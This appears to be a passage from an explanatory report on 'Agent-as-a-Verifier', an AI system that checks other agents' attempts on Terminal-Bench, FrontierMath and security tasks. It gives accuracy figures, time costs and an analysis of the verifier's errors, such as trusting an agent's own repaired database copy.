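The main experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. On 36 tasks, some attempts had passed and others had failed, and the verifier had to pick one that had passed. Agent-as-a-Verifier did so on 30, compared with 24 for a system that used the same model, GPT-5.6-luna, to score the text of each attempt. The scoring rule may favour Agent-as-a-Verifier somewhat, because it gives credit if any of the top-ranked attempts passed, and Agent-as-a-Verifier's five possible verdicts are likely to produce more ties than fine-grained scores.

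The verifier also helped agents while they were still working. With its feedback, the same agent solved 11 of 12 public FrontierMath problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. Each agent tried each task only once. The runs also took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may have come from the extra work rather than the quality of the checks. Verifying a finished attempt took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three. That could be reasonable for important software but would be far too slow for a $40 refund.

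Of the six tasks on which the verifier failed to pick a successful attempt, two involved tests that it couldn't run. In two others, it read the task too literally. For example, it rejected a correct program because it imported a standard Python module that the task hadn't named. In the remaining two, it checked the agent's work against something the agent had produced. One of these tasks was to recover a damaged database, and the verifier treated the agent's repaired copy as the correct version. A stronger model fixed some of the verifier's other errors but repeated the database and module mistakes.

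In the refund example, comparing the shop's record with the agent's own note of what the customer wanted would repeat the database mistake. If the agent had written down "kettle", a signed receipt for a $40 kettle refund would match the note even if the customer had asked for something else. The check has to compare the shop's record with the customer's message.
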